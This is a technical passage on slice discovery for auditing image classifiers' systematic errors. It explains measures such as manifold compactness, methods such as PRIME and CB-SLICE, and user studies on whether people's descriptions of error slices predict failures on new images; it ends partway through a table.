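Precision at 10 and SpotCheck's measures all require a list of known slices, which an auditor doesn't have. Yu and colleagues proposed manifold compactness, which needs only an embedding. Their reasoning is that images occupy a small, curved part of the embedding space, called a manifold, and that straight-line distances across the space can be misleading. They therefore link each image only to its k nearest neighbours, with k = 10 in their experiments. The manifold compactness of a slice S is

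MC(S) = (1 / |S|) × Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j in S

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the k nearest neighbours of image i, and 0 otherwise. It is the average number of an image's k nearest neighbours that are also in the slice, and it can't exceed k.

Take six images that lie along a line, with k = 2.

| Image | Position | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B, C |
| B | 1 | A, C |
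| C | 2.5 | A, B |
| D | 5.5 | C, E |
| E | 8 | D, F |
| F | 9 | D, E |

The links have a direction. C is one of D's two nearest neighbours, but D is not one of C's.

| Slice | Links inside the slice | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 6/3 = 2.00 |
| D, E, F | 5 | 5/3 = 1.67 |
| A, B, E | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| A, D, F | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| All six | 12 | 12/6 = 2.00 |

The last row shows why a fair comparison needs slices of the same size. A slice that contains the whole dataset always gets the maximum score, because no neighbour can lie outside it. Yu and colleagues therefore take the same number of images from each method.

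Even among slices of equal size, one that merges two concepts can score as high as one that contains a single concept, because the measure checks whether each image has similar images in the slice. With k = 10, a slice of 20 zebras and 20 buses can score 10, just like a slice of 40 zebras, if every image's ten nearest neighbours are of its own kind and in the slice.

Yu and colleagues tested the measure on slices of celebrity photographs that people had already labelled, taking 150 images at a time. The score should rise as the description gets narrower, and it did, from 0.07 for all faces to 0.35 for people with blond hair and 0.38 for blond women. Variance, the usual measure of spread, should fall, but it was sometimes higher for the narrower group, as with blond men compared with all blond people.

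The slice discovery method MCSD includes compactness in its search. It gives images that lie close together a bonus equal to the number of neighbour links inside the slice times a weight λ. For celebrities with blond hair, raising λ from 0 to 2 increased the compactness of the returned slice from 2.9 to 8.1. The classifier's accuracy on the slice rose from 28% to 34%, still far below its 76% on all blond people. The researchers saw only men in the slice.

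One evaluation compared MCSD with three other methods on 886 publicly released settings from Eyuboglu and colleagues' framework. The columns give the reason the model failed.

| | Precision at 10: correlated cue | Rare subject | Wrong labels | Compactness: correlated cue | Rare subject | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32% | 29% | 43% | 4.8 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Domino | 36% | 53% | 52% | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
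| PlaneSpot | 26% | 18% | 29% | 2.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| MCSD | 47% | 61% | 61% | 6.2 | 7.8 | 8.7 |

MCSD's lead in compactness is expected because it searches for compact groups. Its lead in precision is better evidence because the search had no access to the annotations that define the known slices. Compactness and precision also rank the methods in the same order, except that Spotlight and Domino swap places when the fault comes from a correlated cue. This supports compactness as a measure, though four methods are too few to show that compactness and precision usually agree.

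### Why PlaneSpot comes first in one test and last in another

PlaneSpot had the highest discovery rate on SpotCheck, COCO and OpenImages, but it came last in every column of the comparison by Yu and colleagues. The switch from synthetic images to photographs can't fully explain this difference, because PlaneSpot also led on COCO, which contains photographs.

One likely reason is that SpotCheck's models are almost always wrong inside a faulty slice, so the classifier's confidence separates that slice from everything else. On the 20 models used to choose PlaneSpot's settings, PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 0.57 without the confidence coordinate and 0.95 with it. Confidence is a much weaker clue in the framework of Eyuboglu and colleagues, where a ten-point gap was enough for a slice to count as faulty.

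The settings may matter too. The weight PlaneSpot gives to confidence suited SpotCheck because the researchers had tuned it on similar models. When Yu and colleagues tested PlaneSpot on blond celebrities, the classifier was right on 68% of PlaneSpot's slice, compared with 76% of all blond people, so PlaneSpot had hardly found an error slice. They also gave the methods CLIP embeddings, whereas PlaneSpot's designers had used the classifier's own embeddings.

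The scoring also differs. SpotCheck accepts up to ten groups, lets several of them cover one slice and ignores the order of images within a group. Yu and colleagues mainly evaluated the single worst slice from each method, and precision at 10 depends entirely on which images the method ranks highest. A method that splits a concept into three clean groups can therefore do well on SpotCheck but badly on a test that scores only one group.

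No experiment has separated these causes. Each ranking measures how well methods recover a particular kind of fault under particular scoring rules, so an auditor can't assume that the method that ranks first in either will produce the most coherent groups for another model. A group can also be compact without being an error slice. On X-rays of ill patients, PlaneSpot's slice was more compact than Domino's (3.7 against 1.5), but the model's accuracy on it was 43%, barely below the 46% for all ill patients.

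### Close for the network, close for a person

All these methods depend on the embedding used to measure similarity. On SpotCheck's drawings, replacing CLIP with the classifier's own embedding raised Domino's discovery rate from 0.64 to 0.80. On natural photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that CLIP did better, with a precision at 10 nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own embedding. This is probably because CLIP was trained on internet images, which makes it better at grouping photographs than drawings of striped squares. The images and their concepts stayed the same when the embedding changed, so a low similarity score can reflect a poor embedding as well as an incoherent group.

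There is some direct evidence that closeness in an embedding agrees with human judgements of similarity. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), a study of how people name things in conversation, found that people's judgements of how similar two images were reliably followed the distances in a fine-tuned CLIP model. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a larger study by Du and colleagues, in which people and two AI models made 4.7 million judgements about which of several objects was the odd one out, covering 1,854 objects in total. The dimensions that best explained the models' choices, such as "animal-related", closely matched those for people.

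Neither result shows that a cluster of errors will share a concept. Du and colleagues studied the choices models made when asked, which may differ from the distances an auditor measures in CLIP. Agreeing that a dog is more like a cat than like a hammer is also easier than recognising "cars photographed from the inside". *Aligned Machine* (2026), which proposes a new test of embeddings against human comparisons, points out that the usual tests rate isolated pairs and so reveal little about how larger sets of items relate. A slice is such a set, and each of its images may resemble the next for a different reason. The paper also notes that people often disagree about the ratings.

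Researchers who have looked at the groups could identify a shared concept in some but not in others. In a model that predicted perceived gender from faces, Spotlight found faces in profile, young children and faces in shadow. In a set of driving scenes, MCSD found pedestrians and traffic lights at night. On chest X-rays, d'Eon and colleagues recognised images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but because they weren't radiologists, they couldn't tell whether the images in other groups shared a medical concept or had nothing in common.

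An embedding can also divide images more finely than a person would. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* gives an example from Domino's published results in which the true slice was people wearing glasses, but the images displayed were all of men. A user might wrongly conclude that the model discriminates by gender. In another case, a model did badly on ties without people, and its embedding placed cats wearing ties far from the other images in that slice. A person can easily see that the two groups belong together, but an algorithm that relies on distance would probably return them separately.

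The classifier's own embedding raises a further difficulty because the classifier learned it for the task. d'Eon and colleagues discuss a bird classifier that relies on whether the background is land or water. Its embedding would mostly represent backgrounds, so Spotlight would have trouble separating the types of bird. This may help an auditor who is looking for that reliance on backgrounds. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the classifier's own embedding came much closer to CLIP's performance when the fault came from a correlated cue, presumably because a model that relies on a cue has to represent it. CLIP may miss cues that only this classifier picked up, and it also picks up other differences, such as the camera types that Ramos and colleagues detected.

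### Using image similarity in an audit

An auditor can start by running the search in both the classifier's own embedding and one from CLIP or a specialist equivalent. A group that appears in both embeddings is less likely to be a quirk of one network. A group that appears only in the classifier's embedding still deserves attention, because it may reflect something only this classifier learned.

A compactness score means little without a baseline. If a random slice contains 5% of the images, about 5% of each image's neighbours will also be in it, so the expected score with k = 10 is 0.5. A stricter baseline uses random sets of errors with the same size and true label as the group, since images of one class tend to lie close together. If the neighbour links inside a group form two clumps, the auditor should look at each clump separately before naming a shared concept.

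An auditor should look at a random sample of the group, because the ten highest-ranked images may be more alike than the rest. Looking at images just outside the group and at other groups of errors from the same class also helps, because they may show that the concept is wider than the group suggests, as with the glasses and the cats in ties. An auditor who finds no coherent group can't conclude that the model has no systematic errors, since Domino missed nearly two thirds of the slices in its own test.

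## Judging by named attributes whether a group shares one concept

An auditor can also work in the opposite order, first choosing a vocabulary of concepts and recording which images show each one, then looking for the concepts or combinations of concepts on which the model fails. Every error slice found this way already has a name, so nobody has to guess what unites a cluster. But the findings depend on whether the vocabulary contains the right concepts and whether the images are labeled correctly.

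### Searching combinations of tags

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, get their vocabulary from a tagging model, a network that lists the objects and attributes it recognises in a picture. For each class, such as "fox", PRIME collects the tags and drops the rare ones, which leaves about 100. It then tests every combination of up to four tags. A combination counts as an error slice if it meets three conditions:

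- At least s images of the class carry all of its tags (s = 30 in one experiment).
- The model's accuracy on these images is at least a points below its accuracy on the whole class (a = 30).
- Removing any one tag gives a wider group on which accuracy is clearly higher, by at least 10 points for a pair of tags, 5 for three tags and 2.5 for four.

The last condition keeps descriptions short by rejecting tags that add nothing. One classifier recognised 86% of apes, but only 42% of those in pictures tagged "hang", "black" and "branch". On images PRIME had not used in its search, accuracy was 41% with all three tags, about 55% with any two and about 70% with any one, so all three belong in the description.

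The search took under five minutes on 88,400 animal pictures in 17 classes and returned 132 error slices. A hundred tags can form about four million combinations of up to four, so some groups will have low accuracy by chance alone. With 30 images, an accuracy near 42% has a standard error of about nine points, so a five-point difference between a group and a wider one may be noise. It is reassuring, though, that 86% of the slices still showed a drop of at least 25 points on new images.

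The tags that pictures share are not enough to establish why a classifier failed on them. For the class "cat", PRIME's error slices included pictures tagged "zoo" and pictures tagged "tiger" and "walk". Some of these may show real tigers, in which case the labels are wrong. Tags can also be ambiguous. The classifier recognised 82% of all foxes but only 35% of those in zoo pictures tagged "white", and the white object could be the fox or something else. The tagging model also makes mistakes. When Rezaei and colleagues checked it on 100 butterfly pictures, 87% of its tags were right, and it found 82% of the tags that applied.

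### Why clustering can miss a group that has a name

Rezaei and colleagues name attributes before grouping images because they doubt that distance in an embedding reflects shared attributes. They measured CLIP distances between celebrity photographs annotated with 40 attributes. Pairs that shared at least five attributes were only slightly closer on average than random pairs (8.9 against 9.5), and 34% of the time such a pair was farther apart than a random one. A clustering algorithm will probably split a slice whose images lie that far apart, or mix it with other images.

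They also took the 50 nearest neighbours of a photograph and counted the attributes that at least 80% of them shared, which averaged 2.9. When they instead chose 50 photographs by their attributes, the group had 7.6 in common. This comparison is weaker evidence, because they chose the second group to maximise the number of shared attributes, and a slice needs only one relevant concept. The distances show that many nameable groups are not compact in CLIP, but they don't measure how often a model fails on such groups.

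### Attributes chosen by safety experts

A tagging model may return many tags that have no bearing on safety. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) start instead from an operational design domain, a specification of the conditions in which a system has to work. For a car that must detect pedestrians, experts might list age, clothing colour and whether the person is partly hidden. CLIP labels every pedestrian for each attribute, and a search program ranks single attributes and pairs of attributes by error rate and group size.

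CLIP's mistakes blur the differences between groups. Suppose a model fails on 45% of people with hats and 4% of people without. If only 60% of the pictures that CLIP labels "hat" show one, the error rate in that group will appear to be 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 4% = 28.6%. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate the true rate with

error(hat) = [error(labelled hat) × q − error(labelled no hat) × (1 − p)] / (p + q − 1)

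where p is the share of "hat" labels that are right and q the share of "no hat" labels that are right. If p is 60% and q is 98%, the observed error rates are 28.6% and 4.8%, and the formula returns 45%. To estimate p and q, a person checks 60 pictures for each attribute.

If p + q is close to 1, the labels carry almost no information about hats, and the method discards the slice. Values somewhat above 1 are also risky. In one set of driving scenes, 71% of the "blurry" labels and 48% of the "not blurry" labels were right. The formula then divides by 0.19, which magnifies sampling errors about fivefold.

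The formula also assumes that the model fails equally often on people with hats whether or not CLIP detected the hat. A dark picture could easily cause both CLIP and the model to make mistakes, and the researchers found that the assumption does not always hold.

They tested the correction on a classifier that had to recognise a person in each of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Human annotations supplied the true rates. All seven of the worst slices after correction involved hats, and they included the six worst according to the annotations. Four of the seven show how well the correction worked:

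| Slice | Error rate with CLIP's labels | After correction | With human annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, woman | 38% | 61% | 69% |
| Hat, young | 34% | 54% | 50% |
| Hat, no beard | 33% | 69% | 51% |
| Hat, not smiling | 36% | 60% | 45% |

The correction helped a great deal in the first two rows and overshot in the others, though Gannamaneni and colleagues consider an overestimate the safer mistake. The classifier's wrong answer was often "artifact", a broad category for manufactured objects. Hats are manufactured objects, so some of these errors may be labelling faults like those in ImageNet's "desktop computer" category.

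### Sentences in place of missing pictures

PRIME and the method based on safety dimensions can test only combinations that occur in their images. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this limit by testing a classifier with text. The classifier takes CLIP embeddings, and CLIP maps images and sentences into one space. An auditor can therefore embed "a photo of a waterbird in a forest" and give the classifier that embedding in place of an image's.

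Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of that space, but the offset between them is nearly the same for every matching pair. Zhang and colleagues remove it by subtracting the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average text embedding from every sentence embedding. A classifier for 80 everyday objects then gave the same answers for pictures and their captions 98% of the time. Agreement was this high partly because most objects are absent from most pictures, and even an untrained classifier gave matching answers 86% of the time. The trained classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, fell from 68% on images to 62% on captions.

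To find error slices, Zhang and colleagues combine attributes into sentences and average the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The next table compares this prediction with the classifier's accuracy on real images. In the bird training data, 95% of each type appeared on its usual background. The shape training data contained only orange triangles and green squares.

| Slice | Predicted from text | Accuracy on images |
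|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 33% | 32% |
| Landbirds on water | 70% | 65% |
| Green triangles | 16% | 6% |
| Orange squares | 30% | 3% |
| Pink triangles | 50% | 99% |
| Red triangles | 57% | Over 99% |

The text revealed the classifier's faults on green triangles and orange squares, neither of which it had seen in training. It also wrongly suggested faults on pink and red triangles, so a bad result from text is a reason to collect pictures of that combination before concluding that the model fails on it. The method works only for classifiers built on a shared image-text embedding, and it works poorly for attributes that are hard to describe, such as texture and orientation.

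### Concept bottleneck models

Tags, CLIP labels and Domino's phrases come from outside the model being tested. Konforti and colleagues object that such descriptions may not reflect how the model reached its answer and may add the biases of another model. For one group of women whom a classifier misclassified, a captioning method produced the keyword "native" and Domino produced "man". These are single examples, and nobody has measured how often outside descriptions mislead.

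The CB-SLICE method uses a concept bottleneck model. A concept encoder predicts concepts such as "black bill" or "forest" from the image, and a label predictor then chooses the label from those concepts alone. Training requires images annotated for every concept, but an auditor can then overwrite one predicted concept and see how the predicted label changes.

CB-SLICE starts from the images that the model got wrong and scores each concept by its influence on the answer:

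T = (1 − c) × D(ŷ₀, ŷ) + c × D(ŷ₁, ŷ)

Here c is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and ŷ is the model's label probabilities. Setting the concept to absent gives the label probabilities ŷ₀, and setting it to present gives ŷ₁. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is 0 if they are identical.

A bottleneck version of the bird detector might give sky a probability of 70%. It would then treat sky as present and give "bird" a probability of 80%, which would fall to 20% if sky were set to absent. D(ŷ₁, ŷ) is 0 because setting sky to present changes nothing, D(ŷ₀, ŷ) is 0.83, and sky's score is 0.3 × 0.83 = 0.25. A concept with the same predicted probability that could lower "bird" only to 75% would score 0.002. CB-SLICE averages these scores over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per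 class.

The score gives little weight to confident mistakes. If the detector assigned a 99% probability to sky that wasn't there, the score would be only 0.01 × 0.83 = 0.008, although correcting the mistake would change the answer just as much.

### How CB-SLICE clusters and explains the errors

CB-SLICE clusters the errors by the model's predictions for the selected concepts. It converts each probability c to log(c / (1 − c)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1, and fits a mixture model similar to Domino's. Two extra terms in the objective favour clusters whose images have the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. For example, landbirds that the model wrongly judged to be medium-sized will tend to end up in the same cluster.

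To explain a cluster, CB-SLICE repeats the calculation of T, but measures how much changing each concept would alter an image's probability of belonging to the cluster. The concepts with the largest effect become the keywords. Each keyword includes whether the model predicted the concept as present or absent, and whether that prediction was right. The keywords show only what sets the cluster apart, and are linked to the wrong label through the earlier selection of influential concepts.

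Checking whether the keywords are right can help identify a remedy. Konforti and colleagues trained a model to add two handwritten digits. In one cluster, the model had misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and answered 5 instead of 6, so it probably needed more varied examples of that digit. In another, it had correctly read both digits as 1 but still got the sum wrong. Nine in ten training images with two 1s were red, but this cluster contained images that weren't, and the label predictor had been trained on too few of those.

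CB-SLICE then ranks the clusters with the score

SI = ρ × ½ × [M + (1 + K) / 2]

- M is misprediction coherence, 1 − H / log L, where H is the entropy of the wrong answers (a measure of how widely they are spread) and L is the number of labels. It is 1 if the model gave every image the same wrong answer, and 0 if the answers are spread evenly over all labels.
- K is semantic compactness, the average cosine similarity between the images' converted concept predictions and the centre of the cluster.
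- ρ = 1 − exp(−N / τ) lowers the score of small clusters. N is the number of images and τ is a setting.

If a cluster's 30 errors split evenly between two wrong answers and there are seven labels, M is 1 − log 2 / log 7 = 0.64. With K = 0.8 and τ = 10, the cluster scores 0.73. It would score 0.90 if all 30 images had received the same wrong answer.

When there are only two labels, the model predicts "waterbird" for every landbird it misclassifies, so M shows only whether a cluster mixes the two classes. The ranking also ignores the images that the model got right, so the auditor still has to measure the performance gap, as in the example of zebras with people.

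### CB-SLICE's results

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known error slices. The table shows results for bottleneck models whose two parts were trained together. Purity is the share of images in the whole matched group, not just its top ten, that belong to the known slice.

| | Precision at 10: Domino | CB-SLICE | Purity: Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 62% | 83% | 24% | 76% |
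| Celebrity faces | 64% | 84% | 53% | 66% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 86% | 91% | 40% | 86% |
| Sums of two digits | 41% | 100% | 2% | 95% |

Some of CB-SLICE's lead over Domino probably arises because it clusters only errors, whereas Domino also clusters correct answers. In the bird dataset, the two known slices make up 5% of the validation images but, going by the reported accuracies, about half of the errors. Drawing ten errors at random from each class would give an average precision at 10 of about 53%. CB-SLICE's 83% is well above that, so the concepts seem to help.

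The benchmark also gave CB-SLICE a list of concepts that included the correct answers. Konforti and colleagues added four backgrounds to the 112 bird concepts and "red" to the digit concepts. The results show that CB-SLICE can pick the relevant concept from a list, but not how it performs when the list omits that concept. The researchers acknowledge that the method needs complete and accurate concept labels.

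Most classifiers in use are not bottleneck models, so an auditor would have to train one as a stand-in, and it may fail differently from the original. An ordinary network recognised 76% of the dogs photographed indoors, while two bottleneck models recognised 48% and 42%. For waterbirds on land, the figures were 75% for the ordinary network and 48% and 64% for the bottleneck models. Keywords from a stand-in may therefore misdescribe the original model. Konforti and colleagues raise the same objection to outside language models.

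Even a bottleneck model lets us inspect only the step from concepts to label. In one cluster, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". Konforti and colleagues point out that it classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so a water background alone does not explain the errors. But the background clearly matters, because the model classified more than 99% of landbirds on land correctly. The concept encoder may have misjudged the birds' size because of the water, and the keywords would not show this.

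### Failures outside the vocabulary

A search can miss a failure or misname it when the vocabulary lacks the right attribute. If an auditor's list for the bird detector included "branch" but not "sky", the search might report that the detector fails on birds on branches, because those pictures often lack sky. The slice would be real and coherent, but it would leave out birds without sky that aren't on branches, and all the false alarms in empty skies.

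Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds weaknesses only along the chosen dimensions. They also ran Spotlight on the classifier that struggled with hats. The worst group Spotlight found contained 4,050 photographs and had an error rate of 92%, higher than any of the hat slices. For each of the five worst hat slices, the images it shared with this group made up only about a third of the two sets combined. Spotlight may have found a weakness that the chosen dimensions could not describe, but the researchers could not tell by looking at the images what they had in common.

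A longer list of tags doesn't always solve the problem. *GH-ESD* argues that failures may not break down into independent tags, especially in object detection. A detector may miss a bicycle because a person is partly hiding it, but the tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden" would also fit a picture in which the bicycle hides the person. Tags also can't easily express that a dumpster looks like a truck.

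GH-ESD therefore describes each possible cause of failure in a whole sentence. A language model proposes these sentences, drawing on general knowledge and on captions of the images. A vision-language model scores how well each object fits each sentence, and GH-ESD keeps the sentences for which errors become more frequent as the score rises.

The researchers tested GH-ESD on faults that experts had described in sentences. Its 102 sentences covered 90% of these faults, and 74% of the sentences matched a fault. HiBug2, which combines tags, produced 3,666 slices that covered 71% of the faults, and 36% of the slices matched one. The language model that judged the matches had also generated GH-ESD's sentences, so it may have favoured their wording. On precision at 10, which relied on human annotations, GH-ESD had a smaller lead of 73% to 63%. Sentences make the vocabulary more expressive but not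 complete, and *GH-ESD* acknowledges that the generated list may omit failures.

### Choosing where to start

Starting from named attributes suits an audit whose requirements people can list in advance, such as detecting pedestrians at night. Unlike clustering, it can also show that the model does well on a named group, if the group has enough images and reliable labels. If a combination of attributes never occurs in the data, text descriptions can help people decide which pictures to collect. Sentences are better than tags for describing failures that depend on how objects relate to each other.

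Clustering is the better starting point when nobody knows what to look for, or when no tagging model works well on the images, which may be true of medical scans. A concept bottleneck makes the most sense when experts have already labelled the concepts and the developers are willing to use the bottleneck model itself.

Many audits can use both methods. An auditor can search the named attributes for slices, set aside the errors in those slices, and cluster the remaining errors. If people recognise a concept in the new clusters, the auditor can add it to the vocabulary and search again on fresh images.

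## Testing whether the description predicts errors on new images

After clustering a model's errors, an auditor still has to describe what the images in each cluster share, while a search over named attributes supplies the description directly. Either way, the description is still untested. If it says that the model misses giraffes near zebras, the model should also miss them in new images that show the two animals together.

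### Why a good fit proves little

A description can fit every failing image and still be wrong about when the model fails, because slice discovery methods select for errors, as in the example of zebras with people. It may also describe the scene but leave out whatever caused the errors. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) give the example of "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", a caption that a program wrote for a cluster of images in which the model missed the broom. The caption is clear, but the model failed on only 10% of new images that matched it.

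Some methods check only how well a description fits the errors already found. The method in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) captions the misclassified images, extracts common keywords and uses CLIP to measure how similar the keywords are to those images. This does not test whether a keyword predicts errors on new images.

To test a description, an auditor writes it down, gathers new images that match it and measures the performance gap on them. The wording has to be precise enough for another person to decide whether an image matches. In their instructions to participants, Johnson and colleagues rejected "small tennis rackets" as ambiguous and suggested "tennis rackets designed for children". Even clear descriptions have borderline cases, so the researchers also wrote a labelling guide. To match "people feeding a giraffe", an image had to show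 at least one person, and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth, so people just standing near a giraffe did not count.

### Fifteen readers and 180 descriptions

Johnson and colleagues used this test to find out how often people describe slices correctly. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO's photographs and chose five of the objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and, as a baseline, four random sets of images in which the network had missed the object, which made 60 slices in total.

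The 15 participants were computer science students with some training or work experience in machine learning. Each described 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, the student saw the top 20 images with the model's errors marked in red, wrote one description and selected the images that matched it. Three students described each slice, for a total of 180 descriptions.

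The researchers then ranked the test images of the object by their CLIP similarity to the description, looked through the top 80 and kept the first 40 that matched. For 44 descriptions they found fewer than 15 matching images, too few to test. They counted a description as correct if its performance gap exceeded 20 points.

Of the 136 descriptions that could be tested, 70 (51%) were correct. The share correct was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. People can evidently learn something from unsorted errors, but Domino's sorting about doubled the share of correct descriptions.

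These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers found and compared the images:

| Matching images | Comparison set | All | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the description | 100 images closest to the object's name | 51% | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Closest to the description | All images of the object | 37% | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Closer to the description than to the object's name | All images of the object | 68% | 48% | 67% | 89% |

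The search in the last row looks for images that fit "a giraffe and zebra" better than they fit "a giraffe". In a trial with five descriptions, 75% of the images it found matched the description, compared with 48% for the ordinary search. But its matching images were also harder. The model was right on 30% of them, compared with 47% for the ordinary search. The three methods ranked in the same order each time, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any of the percentages.

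The study left 44 descriptions untested, so the overall share of correct ones could be anywhere from 39% to 63%. The untested descriptions probably concern rare groups, where models often have real faults. The researchers also drew the matching images from the same test set that Domino and PlaneSpot had searched. A sample could therefore include some of the errors that had suggested the description, which would make the description seem to predict errors better than it does. An auditor can avoid this by using images that the tools did not search.

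The threshold of 20 points is arbitrary, and a description with a gap of 15 points may still describe a real weakness. But Domino did significantly better than random errors at every threshold from 10 to 40 points. The results may not apply to other models or readers. Johnson and colleagues tested one model on everyday objects, and they suggest that people who know their data well, such as clinicians, may interpret slices differently from students.

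### Coherent slices with incorrect descriptions

Students found the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors. On average, a description matched 12.9 of the 20 images for Domino, 12.8 for PlaneSpot and 8.8 for random errors. Domino and PlaneSpot slices were about equally coherent by this measure, but 73% of the descriptions were correct for Domino and 49% for PlaneSpot.

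For slices from these two methods, the number of images a description matched did not predict whether it was correct. The rank correlation between that number and the performance gap was 0.08. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of these slices. Because there were fewer than 90 descriptions, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3.

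The number of matching images is also an imperfect measure of coherence, because a reader can raise it by writing a vaguer description. "Giraffes outdoors" would match almost any slice of giraffes but wouldn't help explain the errors. An auditor can get a description to test from a coherent slice, but needs new images to show that the description is correct.

### When readers disagree

Johnson and colleagues also compared the three students' descriptions of each slice from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three students agreed on only 25% of the 40 slices, only two agreed on 45%, and all three differed on the remaining 30%.

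Two annotators decided which descriptions meant the same thing. Their standard was strict, since "children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" counted as different. But when the annotators disagreed, as they did on 22 of the 120 pairs, the study counted the pair as a match. If those pairs are counted as different instead, the share of matching pairs falls from 40% to 22%.

Some disagreement may come from slices that merge two concepts. In a pilot study, students who could write whatever they liked often combined two groups in one description, as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". The main study allowed only one concept per description, so two students could describe different concepts in the same slice.

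One person's description is weak evidence that people can recognise what a model gets wrong. An auditor can ask several people to describe the same slice of images independently, then test every distinct answer. If only one description predicts errors, the failure can be described, but not in an obvious way. If two do, testing the model on images that match only one of them will help show whether they describe the same fault. If none does, the failure has no interpretation yet, even if everyone found the slice easy to describe.

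Readers who all agree on a description can still be wrong, because they have all seen the same selection of errors. It matters more that people agree on how to apply the description, because if two people given the same wording choose very different images, the performance gap will depend on who chose them.

### Choosing between a broad and a narrow description

Readers may also disagree because one has described a wider group than another. Suppose a slice of the data consists mostly of images of pizzas on which a model missed the broccoli. One reader writes "broccoli on pizza", another "broccoli mixed into a cooked dish" and a third "broccoli with other food". Each description includes everything covered by the one before it.

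The auditor gathers 500 new images of broccoli and sorts them into groups that don't overlap. The numbers are invented.

| New images of broccoli | Broccoli found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| On pizza | 24 of 60 | 40% |
| Mixed into another cooked dish | 64 of 140 | 46% |
| Beside other food | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Without other food | 97 of 100 | 97% |

The model finds the broccoli in 345 of the 500 images, or 69%, and misses it in 155. The three descriptions compare as follows:

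| Description | Accuracy | Gap from all broccoli | Misses covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli on pizza | 40% | 29 points | 36 (23%) |
| Broccoli mixed into a cooked dish | 44% | 25 points | 112 (72%) |
| Broccoli with other food | 62% | 7 points | 152 (98%) |

If the developers chose the description with the largest gap, they would pick "broccoli on pizza". They might then photograph hundreds of pizzas and leave 76 misses in other cooked dishes unexplained. If they chose the description that covers the most misses, they would pick "broccoli with other food", which includes 200 images on which the model does fairly well.

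A better way is to measure accuracy on only the images that each wider description adds. Going from pizza to all cooked dishes adds 140 images with an accuracy of 46%. The difference from 40% could easily be chance, so the wider description is better. Going on to all broccoli with other food adds 200 images with an accuracy of 80%, so the auditor should stop at "broccoli mixed into a cooked dish". PRIME similarly rejects a combination containing a tag that doesn't make the group clearly harder.

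Narrow descriptions can also make one fault look like several. *HiBug2* (2025) defines error slices by combinations of tags, such as an object's colour and pose. In one experiment, fixing one slice also improved the model's performance on slices that shared some of its tags, which suggests a common weakness.

### Looking for counter-evidence

Testing pizzas alone would never have shown that "broccoli on pizza" was too narrow. Peter Wason studied a similar mistake in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and let them test other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who suspected "even numbers that go up by two" could test 8, 10, 12 and many similar sets, and would always be told that they followed the rule. Only six of the 29 participants got the rule right on their first attempt.

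*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) retells this experiment and adds a qualification from later research. An example that fits a guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower. So in an audit, new images that match a description can show that it is wrong or too broad. To find out whether it is too narrow, the auditor has to look at similar images that don't match.

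Johnson and colleagues observe that most existing tools retrieve images similar to those that already support a description. They propose retrieving examples that contradict the description instead. For "broccoli on pizza", these would include pizzas on which the model found the broccoli. They expect this to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, but have not tested whether it does. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) reports an encouraging result from psychology, in which instructions to look for evidence both for and against a hypothesis reduced a closely related bias from 50% to 27.5%.

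### Refining a description with AdaVision

Gao and colleagues built AdaVision, a tool that lets people revise a description while they test it. The user types a phrase such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with text. The user marks some of the tested model's answers as right or wrong and some images as off-topic. The next search combines the phrase with the embeddings of up to three images, preferably ones the model got wrong, to find more images like them. The user can then narrow the description, perhaps to stop signs partly covered by snow. GPT-3, a language model, suggests other groups of images to test.

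Participants in a 40-person study found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool as with a version that searched only by phrase. Twelve of them found at least two faulty groups in a 15-to-20-minute session with the full tool, compared with one person using the phrase-only version.

Because AdaVision steers towards failures, the error rate during a session is weak evidence that the description predicts errors. Gao and colleagues therefore ran a separate test. They searched for images using only the wording of each final description, left out images that users had already seen, and checked the first 50 matches. They compared AdaVision with two versions of Domino in which a program wrote the descriptions. The test covered six ImageNet categories, such as "broom" and "lemon", and two classifiers, the large ViT-H/14 and the older ResNet-50.

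| Source of the description | Failure rate, ViT-H/14 | Failure rate, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the category's name | 1% | 16% |
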